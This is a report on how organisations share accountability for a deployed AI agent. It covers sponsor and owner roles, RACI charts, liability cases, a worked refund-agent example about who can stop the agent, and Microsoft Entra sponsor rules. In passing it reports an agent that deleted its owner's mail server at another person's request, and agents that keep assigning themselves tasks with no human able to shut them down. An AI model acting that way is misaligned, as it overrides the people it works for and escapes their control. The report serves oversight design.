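# Shared ownership of a deployed AI system: when several people are accountable for one agent

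## What can be shared when several people answer for one AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or accounts, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. A chatbot can explain a shop's returns policy, but an agent can also read a complaint, look up the order and refund the customer. Organisations that deploy an agent usually assign several people to it and often call this shared ownership. The phrase can mean that people share the work on the agent, the duty to answer for what it does, or legal liability for the harm it causes. An arrangement that divides the work may still leave one person with all the liability.

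### The agent and the people around it

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents as systems that usually plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. The agents IMDA describes use a language model to work out the steps. Written instructions define the agent's role, a memory holds earlier exchanges, and tools let it write to a database or make a payment. The organisation adds controls, such as access limits and required human approvals, and keeps logs. Once deployed, or put to real use, the agent signs in under an agent identity, the directory record that holds its permissions and links log entries to it.

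IMDA separates what an agent can act on (its action-space) from how freely it chooses its own steps (its autonomy). One agent may be allowed to move money but have to follow a fixed procedure, while another may plan its own steps but only be able to read files. Different people may control these settings, such as an administrator who grants permissions and a manager who decides how much the agent does without asking. Human involvement also ranges from a person approving every action to the agent running alone, possibly with an audit afterwards. The less people check actions such as payments beforehand, the more the agent's conduct depends on whoever set its limits.

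Such systems are already common in customer service. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports that, of more than 2,500 industry leaders surveyed, nearly two-thirds had agents running and 74% had rolled back or shut one down. Sinch, a communications software company, commissioned the survey, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

Six kinds of people typically have a hand in one agent:

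- The sponsor answers for the agent's purpose, its access and whether it should continue to exist. Where there are several, the primary sponsor has the final decision and the others are co-sponsors.
- The technical owner administers its configuration and credentials.
- Reviewers confirm or refuse its access, a change to it, or one of its actions.
- The operator runs it from day to day and picks up the cases it cannot finish.
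- Users give it requests or rely on what it produces. They may be staff or customers.
- Outside suppliers provide the model, the platform or the tools.

Organisations divide these roles differently. IMDA describes how PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, allocates them for a system that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the system meets a legitimate business need and remains accountable for its responsible use. A technology risk team advises on controls and access rights, but being named on the chart does not by itself give it the authority to decide. An in-house development group called the AI Factory builds and maintains the system and monitors changes in the underlying model. The staff who use the drafts check and approve them before anyone relies on them.

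The chain of accountability extends beyond the organisation that deploys the agent. In The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, the chief technology officer of GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, lists the model's developer, the makers of the surrounding tools, the platform and cloud providers, the deploying business and the end user, each of whom controls only part of the system.

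### Accountability, task responsibility and liability

In ordinary speech "responsible" covers at least three duties, which often fall on different people.

Accountability is the duty to answer to someone for an outcome and to bear consequences for it. Academic definitions vary widely. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability. Most conceptions involve a relationship in which one party owes an account and another has the standing to demand it. Cranefield and Oren adopt a description of the process in three phases. The accountable person gives information about what happened, the two sides debate it through questions and justifications, and the person who asked reaches a judgement. The judgement may lead to a penalty, but it may equally lead to compensation,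 a correction of the error, or a change of procedure to prevent a recurrence. A record naming an accountable person is therefore incomplete until it also names the person or body to whom they answer.

Task responsibility is the duty to do a particular piece of work, regardless of who answers for the result. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) proposes four tests for assigning such a duty fairly. The organisation should state the duty clearly, the duty should suit the context, the person assigned it should be able to carry it out with the support available, and it should not clash with their other duties. An engineer's duty to make a product safe fails the last test if they are also under orders to meet a deadline that leaves no time for that work.

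Liability is a legal duty to compensate or be punished, and an organisation cannot waive its conditions by how it assigns roles. Negligence, as Porter and colleagues set it out, requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and a harm that the breach caused and that falls within the duty's scope. Criminal law generally requires a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. A contract claim requires a broken term, and with few exceptions only the parties to the contract owe each other anything under it.

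An invented example shows how the three differ. A woman owns a travel agency and trades in her own name. Her sales manager answers to her for an AI agent that sells tickets, and a clerk has the job of loading the new fare rules every Monday. One Monday the clerk forgets, and the agent sells a customer a "refundable" ticket that the airline will not refund. The task was the clerk's, but the sales manager still has to explain to the owner why nobody noticed, and may lose a bonus over it. The owner has to pay the customer, even if she has never heard of the Monday job, because the customer's contract is with her.

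The agent appears in that list only as something that performs tasks. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have a task but no legal or moral duties, since it is not a legal person and, on the dominant philosophical view, not a moral agent either. Air Canada argued the opposite before a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, calling its chatbot "a separate legal entity". The Business Times recounts that in 2022 the chatbot told a traveller, Jake Moffatt, that he could book at full price and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. This was wrong, and the airline refused to give him the discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to pay.

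Liability can also fall on one person when several contributed to the harm. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver, who was there to take over, pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver had been negligent but object that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures.

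Causing an outcome is also different from being accountable for it. Cranefield and Oren cite an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which a bus passenger leaves an empty seat between two strangers, who meet and later marry. The passenger helped bring about the marriage, but nobody will call him to account for it.

### Answering before and answering after

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "What is a person responsible for?" can be a question about duties or about fault. When applied to an AI agent, the first question concerns a duty to prevent future problems. Someone has to set a sensible payment limit, check that the agent keeps to it and stop it when it does not. The second question comes up once something has gone wrong, and concerns a duty to explain what happened and bear the consequences.

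Task responsibility concerns work still to be done, while liability arises only after harm has occurred, since until then there is nothing to compensate. Accountability is harder to place in time, because the hearing takes place afterwards but the prospect of one changes what people do beforehand. Cranefield and Oren, who write mainly about software agents and draw on research into human organisations, expect that a party will put more effort into the task and keep the records it will need if it knows it may have to give an account. They also report a drawback that the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen identified: people who expect scrutiny become warier of change and take fewer risks.

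A person can have one of the two duties without the other. A sponsor who takes over an agent on Monday may have to explain what it did on Sunday, when a predecessor had the duty to prevent. Someone who approves a change has a duty to judge that change properly, yet may have no say in how the agent runs a year later. A person can also owe a full explanation without deserving blame. Porter and colleagues think it fair to blame a person only if that person was a cause of the outcome, could in practice have acted otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or a common standard of care.

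### Joint, divided and layered sharing

Suppose now that two people are to answer for the same agent. They can do so in three forms.

In joint sharing, each person answers for the whole. If two people share an agent this way and it sends money to the wrong customers, anyone entitled to an explanation can demand a full one from either person, and neither can reply that the matter was the other's responsibility. The idea of accountability permits this. Cranefield and Oren allow for several people who owe an account to the same party, although each extra person raises the practical question of who acts first.

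In divided sharing, each person answers for a part. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends drawing up a matrix before deployment that names who owns each function, from data stewardship and deployment approval to incident response and redress for users. The matrix is meant to keep collective involvement from becoming an "accountability vacuum", in which the parties blame one another. Division prevents this only to the extent that the list of functions is complete, because nobody answers for a failure that falls between two entries. Such failures are a large part of what philosophers call the problem of many hands.

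It is also possible to divide in numbers. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) gives each party p, for each harmful event ω, a score R between 0 and 1 on every dimension of responsibility d that matters in the setting. Each dimension carries a positive weight w, and the weights add up to 1. A party's overall responsibility is the weighted sum:

ρ(p, ω) = Σₖ wₖ · R[p, ω, dₖ]

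In an invented example with two dimensions, configuration has a weight of 0.6 and supervision has a weight of 0.4. A technical owner who scores 0.9 on configuration and 0.2 on supervision gets 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. A sponsor who scores 0.1 and 0.8 gets 0.06 + 0.32 = 0.38. If the weights change to 0.3 for configuration and 0.7 for supervision, the technical owner drops to 0.41 and the sponsor rises to 0.59, though neither has done anything differently. The result therefore depends heavily on who picks the weights, and the paper sensibly asks for an explicit record of them. That record would be more useful if made before an incident, because afterward everybody can work out which weights suit them.

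In layered sharing, one person answers for another's work. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of a ship's captain, who is responsible for everything that happens on board. The legal version is vicarious liability, which typically makes an employer liable for a civil wrong that an employee commits. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, states that someone can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution to the harm. Combined with Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame, this means that a person in the upper layer may have to explain a failure, and sometimes pay for it, without being morally to blame. The person in the lower layer still keeps their own duty.

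"Shared ownership" can mean any of these forms. The travel agency's records might list the sales manager and a new finance manager as sharing ownership of the ticket agent. If they share it jointly, the agency's owner can ask either of them for a full account of the bad ticket. If they divide it, with the sales manager answering for what customers hear and the finance manager for payments, the sales manager answers for the bad ticket, and no one may answer for a fare rule that is on neither list. If it is layered, the finance manager answers for how well the sales manager supervises the agent. Mixtures are also common. PwC Singapore divides the work on its drafting system among four groups, but its use case owner must also ensure proper human oversight, and so answers in part for what the reviewers do.

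The word "owner" is also ambiguous. In its documentation on agent identities, Microsoft uses "owner" for the people who handle technical administration and "sponsor" for those accountable for an agent's purpose and lifecycle. In SC Media, a product director at the identity software vendor Saviynt uses "owner" for the accountable human. Two companies could therefore both report that every agent has an owner but mean different things.

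### The refund agent

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds, and the agent may pay up to £200 on each. Maya, the head of customer service, is the agent's primary sponsor. Tom, who works in finance, is co-sponsor. Priya is the technical owner, and Luis, from the security team, is a reviewer.

Priya raises the limit from £200 to £2,000. The change needs two approvals. Maya, Tom and Luis all approve it.

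Over a weekend the agent pays 400 wrong refunds. These could cost the retailer up to £800,000 under the new limit, compared with £80,000 under the old one.

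## Why do many guides insist on one accountable person, and what do critics say?

After the weekend of wrong refunds, the retailer's managing director wants an explanation and has four people to ask. Many guides to AI agents advise giving each agent one accountable person, and by their reasoning this confusion was predictable.

That advice tends to conflate the principle that at least one person must answer for every harm an agent does with the principle that exactly one person must answer for the agent. An agent that nobody is accountable for violates both, while an agent with two equal sponsors violates only the second. The refund agent is harder to classify because Maya is its primary sponsor, but the retailer has never said how much the others answer for.

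### Where the two principles come from

In 2023, OpenAI published an early statement of the "at least one" principle for agents. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, states that it is important that "at least one human entity is accountable for every uncompensated direct harm" an agent causes. A "human entity" can be an individual, a corporation or any other legal entity, but not an AI system alone. A company can therefore satisfy the principle by accepting responsibility for compensation, without naming an employee.

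Shavit and colleagues want somebody to be accountable so that somebody has a reason to take precautions. In their example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys a plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company running the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld permission to spend money, and the airline could have asked for a person's consent. Each of them can blame the others. This reasoning allows for more than one accountable party. Shavit and colleagues expect that several companies will sometimes share a role, but they leave open how to split the duties and say they have no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability.

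Even a requirement for at least one accountable party can be hard to meet. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that when an agent keeps working and nobody can identify its human owner, the search for a responsible person or company may be futile. A retailer's agent is an easier case because the retailer can be sued.

The rule that exactly one person should be accountable comes from management practice, mainly from the RACI chart, a grid that project managers use to allocate work. UCSF's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)*, a guide from a university project office, puts tasks down the side and job titles across the top. R marks whoever is responsible for doing the work, A whoever is accountable for it, C those to consult beforehand and I those to inform afterwards. A row can have any number of Cs and Is but only one A. The University of Essex's *Responsibility matrix*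 has the same rule and tells the chart's author to resolve any row that breaks it.

However, RACI's rule calls for one accountable role per task, which is much weaker than one accountable person per agent. An agent involves many tasks, so a chart for the refund agent could give Maya the A for refund policy, Tom the A for payment limits and Priya the A for credentials. Every row would follow the rule, but the agent would have three accountable people. The columns also hold job titles, so two people with the same title could share an A without the chart showing it.

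Apple's "directly responsible individual", or DRI, is closer to what the guides have in mind. In *How Apple works*, Lashinsky (2011) described meetings that ended with a list of actions and a DRI's name beside each, based on dozens of interviews, many with former employees. A DRI could also be responsible for a whole product. Scott Forstall lost his post as a senior executive in 2012, after the Maps app had embarrassed the company. Fortune's *Inside Apple's major shakeup* (2012) noted that he was the DRI for both Maps and the voice assistant Siri. The magazine had also heard that he refused to sign the public apology for Maps, so the product's failure may not have been the only reason he left.

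Apple is an imperfect precedent, though, because a senior person there could be accountable for something without fully controlling it. Lashinsky also found that the head of its online store did not control the site's photographs, and the head of its shops did not control their stock. Apple says that experts have the right to make decisions in their own areas and that its leaders debate during collective decisions. According to 9to5Mac's summary of an article by Joel Podolny and a co-author, the standard theory is that growing firms split into divisions so that the people accountable for results also control them. Podolny, who ran Apple's internal university, offered Apple as proof that a large firm can do otherwise.

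Guides to AI agents have made the old rule stricter. MindStudio, which sells a platform for building agents and so has an interest in how people manage them, wants one named owner per agent. Its *AI Agent Ownership* calls team ownership "an ownership vacuum with extra steps". The academic taxonomy *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) asks for a designated human owner with genuine accountability for every AI identity, though it does not expressly rule out a second owner. NHIMG, a group that publishes guidance on machine identities and is also an interested party, tells organisations to name a business party and a technical party before an agent acts, but then says that the owner must be "singularly accountable". It comes closest to reconciling these requirements in its guidance on workflows with several technical owners, where the primary owner approves what the agent may do and the others manage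 only their own components.

### The argument for exactly one

The argument for one accountable person usually rests on four premises: people neglect duties they share, somebody has to settle disagreements between teams, an incident needs one contact, and a named person tries harder. Evidence could refute the claims about neglect and effort. The other two are largely matters of organisational design, although one could measure how often teams deadlock or how much time a single contact saves.

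MindStudio says that nobody schedules reviews of a shared agent because everyone assumes a colleague will. It gives no data, but psychologists have studied this pattern for decades as diffusion of responsibility, so the premise is at least plausible. However, it is a stronger argument against dividing duties vaguely than against having several owners. If Maya has to read customer complaints every Monday and Tom has to reconcile payments every Friday, neither can assume that the other is covering for them.

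Disagreement is harder to resolve. Suppose Tom wants the limit back at £200 and Maya wants to keep it at £2,000 because customers complain about delays. Two equal sponsors cannot outvote each other. The retailer can give one of them the final say, send the dispute to their manager, or adopt a default, such as keeping the lower limit until both agree. A default doesn't require anyone senior, but this one lets Tom get his way by refusing to talk. NHIMG warns that controls break down when several teams are involved with an agent and no single owner can change its permissions without waiting for the rest. That is a good reason to give one person the final say, but that person need not be accountable for everything else the agent does.

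The need for a single contact is the weakest of the four arguments for one accountable person, because different people can answer the same incident phone number on different nights.

The argument depends most on its premise about motive, that someone who faces consequences will try to prevent harm. Shavit and colleagues rely on a similar premise, and Forstall's departure shows that consequences can reach a named individual. But the threat of consequences works only if the person can reduce the risk. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, argues that where it was impracticable to prevent a harm, holding the human accountable "supplies no deterrence".

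Direct evidence on the effects of naming one accountable person is scarce, but some comes from the National Health Service (NHS) in England. In April 2014 it introduced a named accountable GP, or family doctor, for every patient aged 75 or over, so that older people would see the same doctor more consistently and need fewer emergency admissions. *The impact of a named GP scheme on continuity of care* (Tammes, Payne and colleagues, 2019) compared patients who were 75 or over throughout with patients who stayed under 75, for two years before the change and two years after. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a patient always saw the same doctor, continuity fell from 0.434 to 0.403 in the older group and from 0.422 to 0.397 in the younger one. After adjustment, the two declines did not differ significantly. Emergency admissions rose in both groups, and rose more among the patients with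 a named doctor. The researchers could not establish why, but they doubted that falling continuity explained the difference, since continuity had fallen about equally in both groups.

Tammes and colleagues' explanation of why the scheme did so little is useful well outside medicine. Most patients already had a doctor listed for them on the practice computer, so the main change was telling them who it was. That doctor was not necessarily the one they usually saw, and the scheme did not guarantee appointments with them. The researchers did not measure whether doctors felt more accountable or compare one named doctor with several, so the study doesn't test whether there should be exactly one. It does count against the idea that naming someone improves results by itself.

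Even if all four premises are true, they support having a casting vote, a telephone number and some named people, but don't show that these must all belong to the same person. The best argument for one person is that some failures fall outside every list of duties. If several people have to answer for such a failure, they can argue about whose list should have included it. This seems a better reason for a primary sponsor than any of the four premises, and it does not depend on a theory of motivation.

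### The argument against

Critics argue that one accountable person may not know enough to make decisions alone. Maya knows what customers expect, but to judge whether the refund limit should be £2,000, she would also need to know how the agent decides, how fraudsters might abuse it and what consumer law requires.

SC Media, a security trade publication, makes a narrower version of the point about identity and access management teams, which control which accounts can reach which systems. These teams can enforce regular credential changes, but they cannot say why a particular agent needs to write to a particular database, or when a marketing campaign has ended and its agents should be removed. If they own everything, agents can pass technical checks while holding access that nobody has justified. The publication therefore wants business units as co-owners, and it rejects full ownership by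 either side. The identity team keeps the standards, the tools and the measures of progress, while the business unit decides what each agent may reach, whether that access should continue and what should trigger its removal. SC Media also wants a named accountable party for each agent, because otherwise nobody responds to alerts. It objects to leaving the business out, and hardly at all to naming individuals.

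In *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner*, published in March by the accounting and consulting firm Crowe, Minard and Mellendorf (2026) call it misguided to give AI risk a single owner. Their example is a chatbot that customer service deploys, data scientists train, engineers monitor and compliance staff govern. When it fails, they say, the root cause is usually a handoff that everyone assumed someone else owned. They would make the business unit accountable for performance and appropriate use, the technology team for monitoring and testing, the legal or compliance team for regulation and fairness, and the risk team for tracking incidents and coordinating repairs.

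Minard and Mellendorf, however, object to having a single owner, typically a department such as IT or compliance, for all of an organisation's AI risk. The retailer could avoid giving one department all its AI risk and still make Maya accountable for the refund agent. They also recommend a RACI chart, and the usual rule for these charts is one accountable role for each category of risk. One complaint they report from a webinar with financial firms fits the case for one accountable person: "We have an AI committee, but no one wants to sign off on risk." Crowe sells help with AI governance and benefits from a complicated division of duties, while MindStudio's business benefits from a clear owner for each agent.

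The consultancy McKinsey, another interested party, suggests that the right answer depends on how independently the agent works. Its *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* separates the people who use an agent's output from those who build and tune the agent. McKinsey expects these groups to have separate lines of accountability where an agent only assists staff, and the lines to merge where agents lead the work. The refund agent pays customers without a person approving each payment, so on this view its lines of accountability would merge. McKinsey offers no evidence for this prediction, which conflicts with the view that more powerful agents need more owners.

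Defenders of the single sponsor reasonably reply that Maya does not have to know consumer law, because she can consult a lawyer, as RACI's "Consulted" role allows. MindStudio likewise lets a team support the owner while one person remains accountable. The critics' best answer is that a sponsor who cannot assess the lawyer's or the engineer's advice has little to add to it. When something goes wrong, she can only repeat what the specialists told her, which the managing director could have learned by asking them directly.

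A single person also has limited time. MindStudio suggests a 15-minute check of each agent every two weeks, so a sponsor with 40 agents would spend ten hours a fortnight on checks alone. The retailer can solve that by dividing the agents among more sponsors while still giving each agent only one. MindStudio itself says that having one or two people own everything does not scale. But adding sponsors this way does not solve the problem of absence, because an agent still has no sponsor while its only one is on holiday. It does not help with conflicts of interest either. If Maya's bonus depends on how quickly customers get their money, she is a poor choice as the only judge of a higher refund limit.

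The last objection is that the accountable person may lack power over the agent. NHIMG says that naming someone is not real governance if that person cannot influence the agent's access or operating rules. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. People around an agent often treat the owner as responsible anyway, so a sponsor without real control may end up taking the blame. A defender of "exactly one" can reply that the organisation should give the sponsor that power, and a critic can agree while doubting that it often will.

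### Who can stop the refund agent at 3 a.m. on Sunday?

Governance specialists quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) worried that agents could keep giving themselves tasks with no clear human owner to shut them down. The danger is greater when an agent can change records or move money, because some of the harm can't be undone.

Suppose the 400 wrong refunds are spread evenly over the 48 hours of Saturday and Sunday, and an alarm goes off at 3 a.m. on Sunday. By then the agent has paid 225 of them. The other 175 could cost up to £350,000 at the new limit, so each hour of delay costs up to about £16,700. The retailer now needs someone with stop authority, the power to disable the agent without asking anyone else.

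| Arrangement | Who can stop the agent | What is likely to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One sponsor | Maya | She is asleep or on a flight |
| Sponsor with deputy | Maya, or Tom in her place | Tom waits for Maya, or is unsure whether he may act |
| Division by duty | Whoever has stopping on their list, possibly nobody | The alarm fits several lists or none |
| Committee | Any two of Maya, Tom and Luis together | Two people have to wake up and agree |
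| Rota | Luis, who is on call this weekend | He does not know why the limit went up |

If Maya is the only sponsor, stopping the agent depends on reaching her by phone. If she sleeps until nine, the agent pays another 50 wrong refunds, worth up to £100,000. Reaching her is also not enough if only Priya can disable the agent's identity, because Maya then has the authority to order a stop but no way to carry it out.

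A deputy fixes this if the rules let Tom act without Maya's permission. For example, the retailer could say that Tom stops the agent if Maya has not responded within ten minutes. He would sometimes stop an agent that Maya had decided to leave running, but that is a minor drawback here. A rule that he takes over "in her absence" is not enough, because at 3 a.m. he cannot tell whether she is absent or already dealing with the problem.

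Dividing accountability by duty can make it unclear who should act when an alarm goes off. Tom is responsible for wrong payments, Priya for the changed setting, Maya for what customers hear, and Luis for fraud, which could explain a burst of large refunds. Each therefore has some reason to think a colleague should act. Minard and Mellendorf recognise this problem and advise organisations to decide in advance who can stop what, and under what conditions. In practice, this means adding a separate row to the chart for stopping the agent.

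The committee does worst because no member can act alone, even under the two-approval rule that the retailer uses for changes. It could give its chair emergency power, and most committees probably should, but the chair would then be in sole charge at 3 a.m. and the committee would have no real role.

A rota works best on Sunday, since Luis expects the call and has the off switch to hand. But he knows less than Maya would. He does not know whether a £1,900 refund is an error or a customer returning a sofa, and he may hesitate to shut off a service that thousands of people use. The retailer can make that decision easier by letting him stop only part of the service. Shavit and colleagues recommend being able to halt either the whole agent or one category of action, for example by revoking access to financial credentials. Luis could then suspend payments and leave the agent answering questions.

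Shavit and colleagues also want more than one party to be able to turn an agent off. They have in mind the company running the agent and the data centre hosting it, but the same reasoning applies to colleagues within one firm. Minard and Mellendorf caution that if everyone can say stop, governance becomes an obstacle. That concern is stronger when stopping the agent could do harm, such as when it is helping in an emergency. Pausing refunds annoys customers, but the retailer can still pay them on Monday, whereas it may never recover money sent to the wrong people.

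Somebody has to decide on Monday whether the agent pays refunds again, and whether the limit should be £200 or £2,000. A rota is a poor way to choose that person, because if Priya takes over the on-call phone at 9 a.m., she will be judging her own change.

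## How do identity systems record several accountable people, and what happens when one leaves?

Luis can stop the refund agent on Sunday night only if his account has permission in the retailer's directory, the database that holds an organisation's accounts and controls what each may do. Microsoft has published rules on who may hold which role in Entra Agent ID, the part of its Entra directory service that handles agents. Those rules could apply to many agents. According to Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026), Microsoft announced at its Ignite 2026 conference that Agent 365, its platform for managing agents, held more than 50 million. This is Microsoft's own count and may include many agents that do little work.

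### What owners, sponsors and managers can do

In Entra, a person can be an agent's technical owner, sponsor or manager. The manager places the agent in the company's hierarchy, much as a line manager does for an employee. For the refund agent, Priya would be the owner, and Maya and Tom would be sponsors.

The table follows the description of these roles by Microsoft, with the corrections that the company made in September 2026.

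| | Owner | Sponsor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can hold the role | A person or a software account | A person or certain kinds of group | A person |
| Compulsory? | No | Yes, at least one | No |
| Change settings and credentials | Yes | No | No |
| Change the list of sponsors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disable the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Re-enable the agent | Yes | No | No |
| Request access for the agent | Yes | Yes | Only for its user account |

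The sponsor has less technical power than the owner but is the only one of the three roles that Entra requires. Owners are optional, and an owner can be a service principal (an account that a program uses), which lets another system manage the agent automatically. An agent could therefore have no human owner. Its sponsor must be a person or a group, although that person can be a guest from another organisation.

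Luis has none of these roles. He reviews changes to the agent, but that does not let him disable it. Before putting him on the weekend rota, the retailer would have to make him a sponsor or an owner, or give him an administrator's role, and each would give him much more than the ability to disable the agent. As a sponsor, he could delete the agent, and the directory would list him as accountable for a business purpose he knows little about. As an owner, he could change its credentials. With Microsoft's Agent ID Administrator role, he could manage agent identities across the whole organisation. The retailer would probably make him a sponsor, and anyone who read the list of sponsors a year later could not tell that he was there only to stop the agent in an emergency.

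Disabling an agent blocks users from reaching it and stops Entra from issuing it tokens, the temporary credentials that software uses to access other systems. Microsoft lets owners and sponsors disable an agent from an ordinary account page, so Maya would not need an administrator's console at 3 a.m. However, a token the agent already holds may keep working until it expires, so the retailer should test how quickly payments stop.

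Several agents can share one identity. According to Microsoft, the unpublished agents in a project on Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, share a single identity, and each gets its own only when it is published. Until then, a sponsor of the shared identity is accountable for every agent that uses it, and disabling that identity stops them all. Companies can also create many agent identities from one parent definition, called a blueprint. The blueprint has its own owners and sponsors, so Maya could sponsor the refund agent while somebody else sponsors its blueprint. An administrator who disables the blueprint blocks every agent made from it.

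### Up to 100 sponsors, and none of them primary

In Entra, an agent identity can have up to 100 sponsors, of which at most five can be groups. Every member of a sponsoring group has a sponsor's rights, so more than 100 people can hold those rights. If an agent had 95 individual sponsors and five groups of 200 people with no overlap, 1,095 people could disable it. Owners must be listed individually because Entra does not accept groups as owners.

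Entra accepts only some kinds of group as sponsors. Dynamic groups, whose membership follows a rule such as "everyone in customer service", qualify. So do Microsoft 365 groups, the kind that teams use for shared email and files, even if their members are picked by hand. Security groups with hand-picked members no longer qualify for new assignments, although existing assignments still work. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) gives speed as the reason, since administrators need to be able to look up quickly who is responsible for an agent and which agents a given person is responsible for.

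A dynamic group updates its own membership, but not instantly. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* says Entra can take up to 24 hours after a change to recognise somebody's rights as a sponsor. If the refund agent's sponsor is a group of customer service managers, and a new manager joins on the Saturday morning of the wrong refunds, she might be unable to stop the agent until Sunday morning. By then it would have made 200 of the 400 payments, worth up to £400,000, unless she had reached a colleague whose rights Entra already recognised. A dynamic group can also lose its last member, for example when a company renames a department and forgets to change the group's membership rule. The empty group could then still be listed as the agent's sponsor, with nobody in it to answer for the agent.

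Microsoft's description of the roles does not rank an agent's individual sponsors. Some agents also have a user account, which they need for services designed for people, and can have separate sponsors for their identity and their account. For these agents, Microsoft recommends treating the identity's sponsor as the "primary user or group" responsible. This ranks the identity's sponsors above the account's, but it does not rank Maya above Tom. The retailer has to record elsewhere that Maya has the final decision, and Entra will not enforce it.

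The software therefore lets Tom disable the agent even if Maya wants it running. He can also delete it, but only in a way that an owner can reverse. He has permission to change the list of sponsors, which presumably includes removing Maya. As a sponsor, he may need another tool to do this, because Microsoft's instructions for editing the list in its administration console are addressed to administrators and owners.

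Neither Maya nor Tom can turn the agent back on. Microsoft's documentation used to contradict itself about whether sponsors could do this. One passage said that owners could re-enable an agent "unlike sponsors", while another said sponsors could enable one. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers*, from EntraDiff, a site that tracks changes to the documentation, shows that Microsoft dropped the second statement and told sponsors to ask an owner or administrator for help. Microsoft made a matching change to its instructions for sponsors, which EntraDiff's *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026) dates to 4 September. Given the earlier contradiction, Microsoft may have been correcting its text rather than changing the product.

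An agent that is easier to stop than to restart suits the retailer, which can pay delayed refunds on Monday. But a sponsor who knows she cannot undo a stop may hesitate at 3 a.m., when a few more minutes could help her decide whether the alarm is false. The retailer can make hesitation less likely by also having an owner or administrator on call.

The rule works less well on Monday morning. Maya is accountable for whether the agent should be running, but she cannot restart it. Priya can, even though the retailer is still investigating her change to the refund limit. Microsoft mentions no requirement for a sponsor's consent. If Priya re-enables the agent, Tom can disable it again, and they could keep reversing each other. The retailer needs its own rule that an owner may restart an agent only after a named sponsor agrees.

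Priya could also have become a sponsor without intending to. When someone creates an agent through an application, Entra makes them its sponsor by default unless they name someone else. Administrators of agent identities are exempt from this default because Microsoft does not want to burden them with responsibility for individual agents. A program that creates an agent without a person involved has to name a sponsor.

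If Priya set up the refund agent and left the sponsor field empty, the directory would list her, an engineer, as accountable for customer service policy, perhaps while Maya assumed that the job was hers. Microsoft expects a published agent's sponsors to come from the team that uses it, but the rules it lists do not require the owner and the sponsor to be different people. Microsoft presents the separation of business and technical roles as the point of the design, but that separation depends on somebody filling in the field properly.

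### When a sponsor leaves

Suppose that Maya resigns a month after the wrong refunds. She reports to the managing director, and Tom is still a co-sponsor. In a well-configured system, her departure would go as follows:

1. The retailer records her leaving date, which starts a leaver workflow, an automated series of tasks for departing staff.
2. Entra emails Maya's manager and her co-sponsor to tell them that the agent's sponsorship is about to change.
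3. Her sponsorship passes to the managing director. Tom's stays as it was.
4. The managing director checks what the agent does and what it can reach, then keeps the role or gives it to somebody better placed.

The software can carry out the second and third steps, but a company cannot assume that both will happen. An earlier list from Microsoft has only two tasks for a sponsor's departure: an email to the manager and an email to co-sponsors. Both were still in preview, meaning customers could try them before general release. A later list adds a third task, transferring the sponsorship to the manager. By 2 June, Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra pushes passkeys, tightens identity security* (2026) included automatic transfer and the notices among the features reaching general availability.

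Microsoft's documents differ on whether the transfer needs to be set up. Its overview describes the transfer as automatic, while its guide to workflows lists it as a task for an administrator to select. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* supports the first reading and warns that without the workflows an agent passes to the manager "silently". The agent keeps its permissions and continues working, and nobody tells the manager. The retailer could find out which description is right by creating a test agent with a test sponsor and then removing the sponsor.

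After a silent transfer, an agent has a sponsor on record but nobody overseeing it. The directory lists the managing director, who may never have heard of the agent and will not check its refunds or respond to its alarms. Microsoft calls this "orphaned accountability". It may be worse than an empty sponsor field, because a search for agents without sponsors will not find the agent.

It is also questionable whether sponsorship should go to the manager when a co-sponsor is available. The managing director has more authority than Tom and will probably appoint Maya's replacement, so a manager is a reasonable choice for an agent with only one sponsor. But Tom knows the agent and already answers for it, so the company might do better to let him take over and tell the managing director. In Entra, however, Tom has nothing to take over, because he already has the same powers as Maya. Her final say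 existed only in the retailer's own records, and it lapses unless somebody updates them.

Transfers can also pile up. If a manager has eight team leaders who each sponsor 15 agents, and three of the leaders leave within a year without anyone reassigning their agents, the manager inherits 45. At the rate MindStudio suggests, checking them would take more than 11 hours a fortnight, so the manager would probably stop checking.

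Some sponsors, such as the managing director and perhaps a guest from another company, have no manager to take over when they leave. Microsoft's overview does not say who becomes the sponsor then. A second sponsor is the obvious protection, and this is a stronger reason for shared sponsorship than most of the reasons critics of single sponsorship give.

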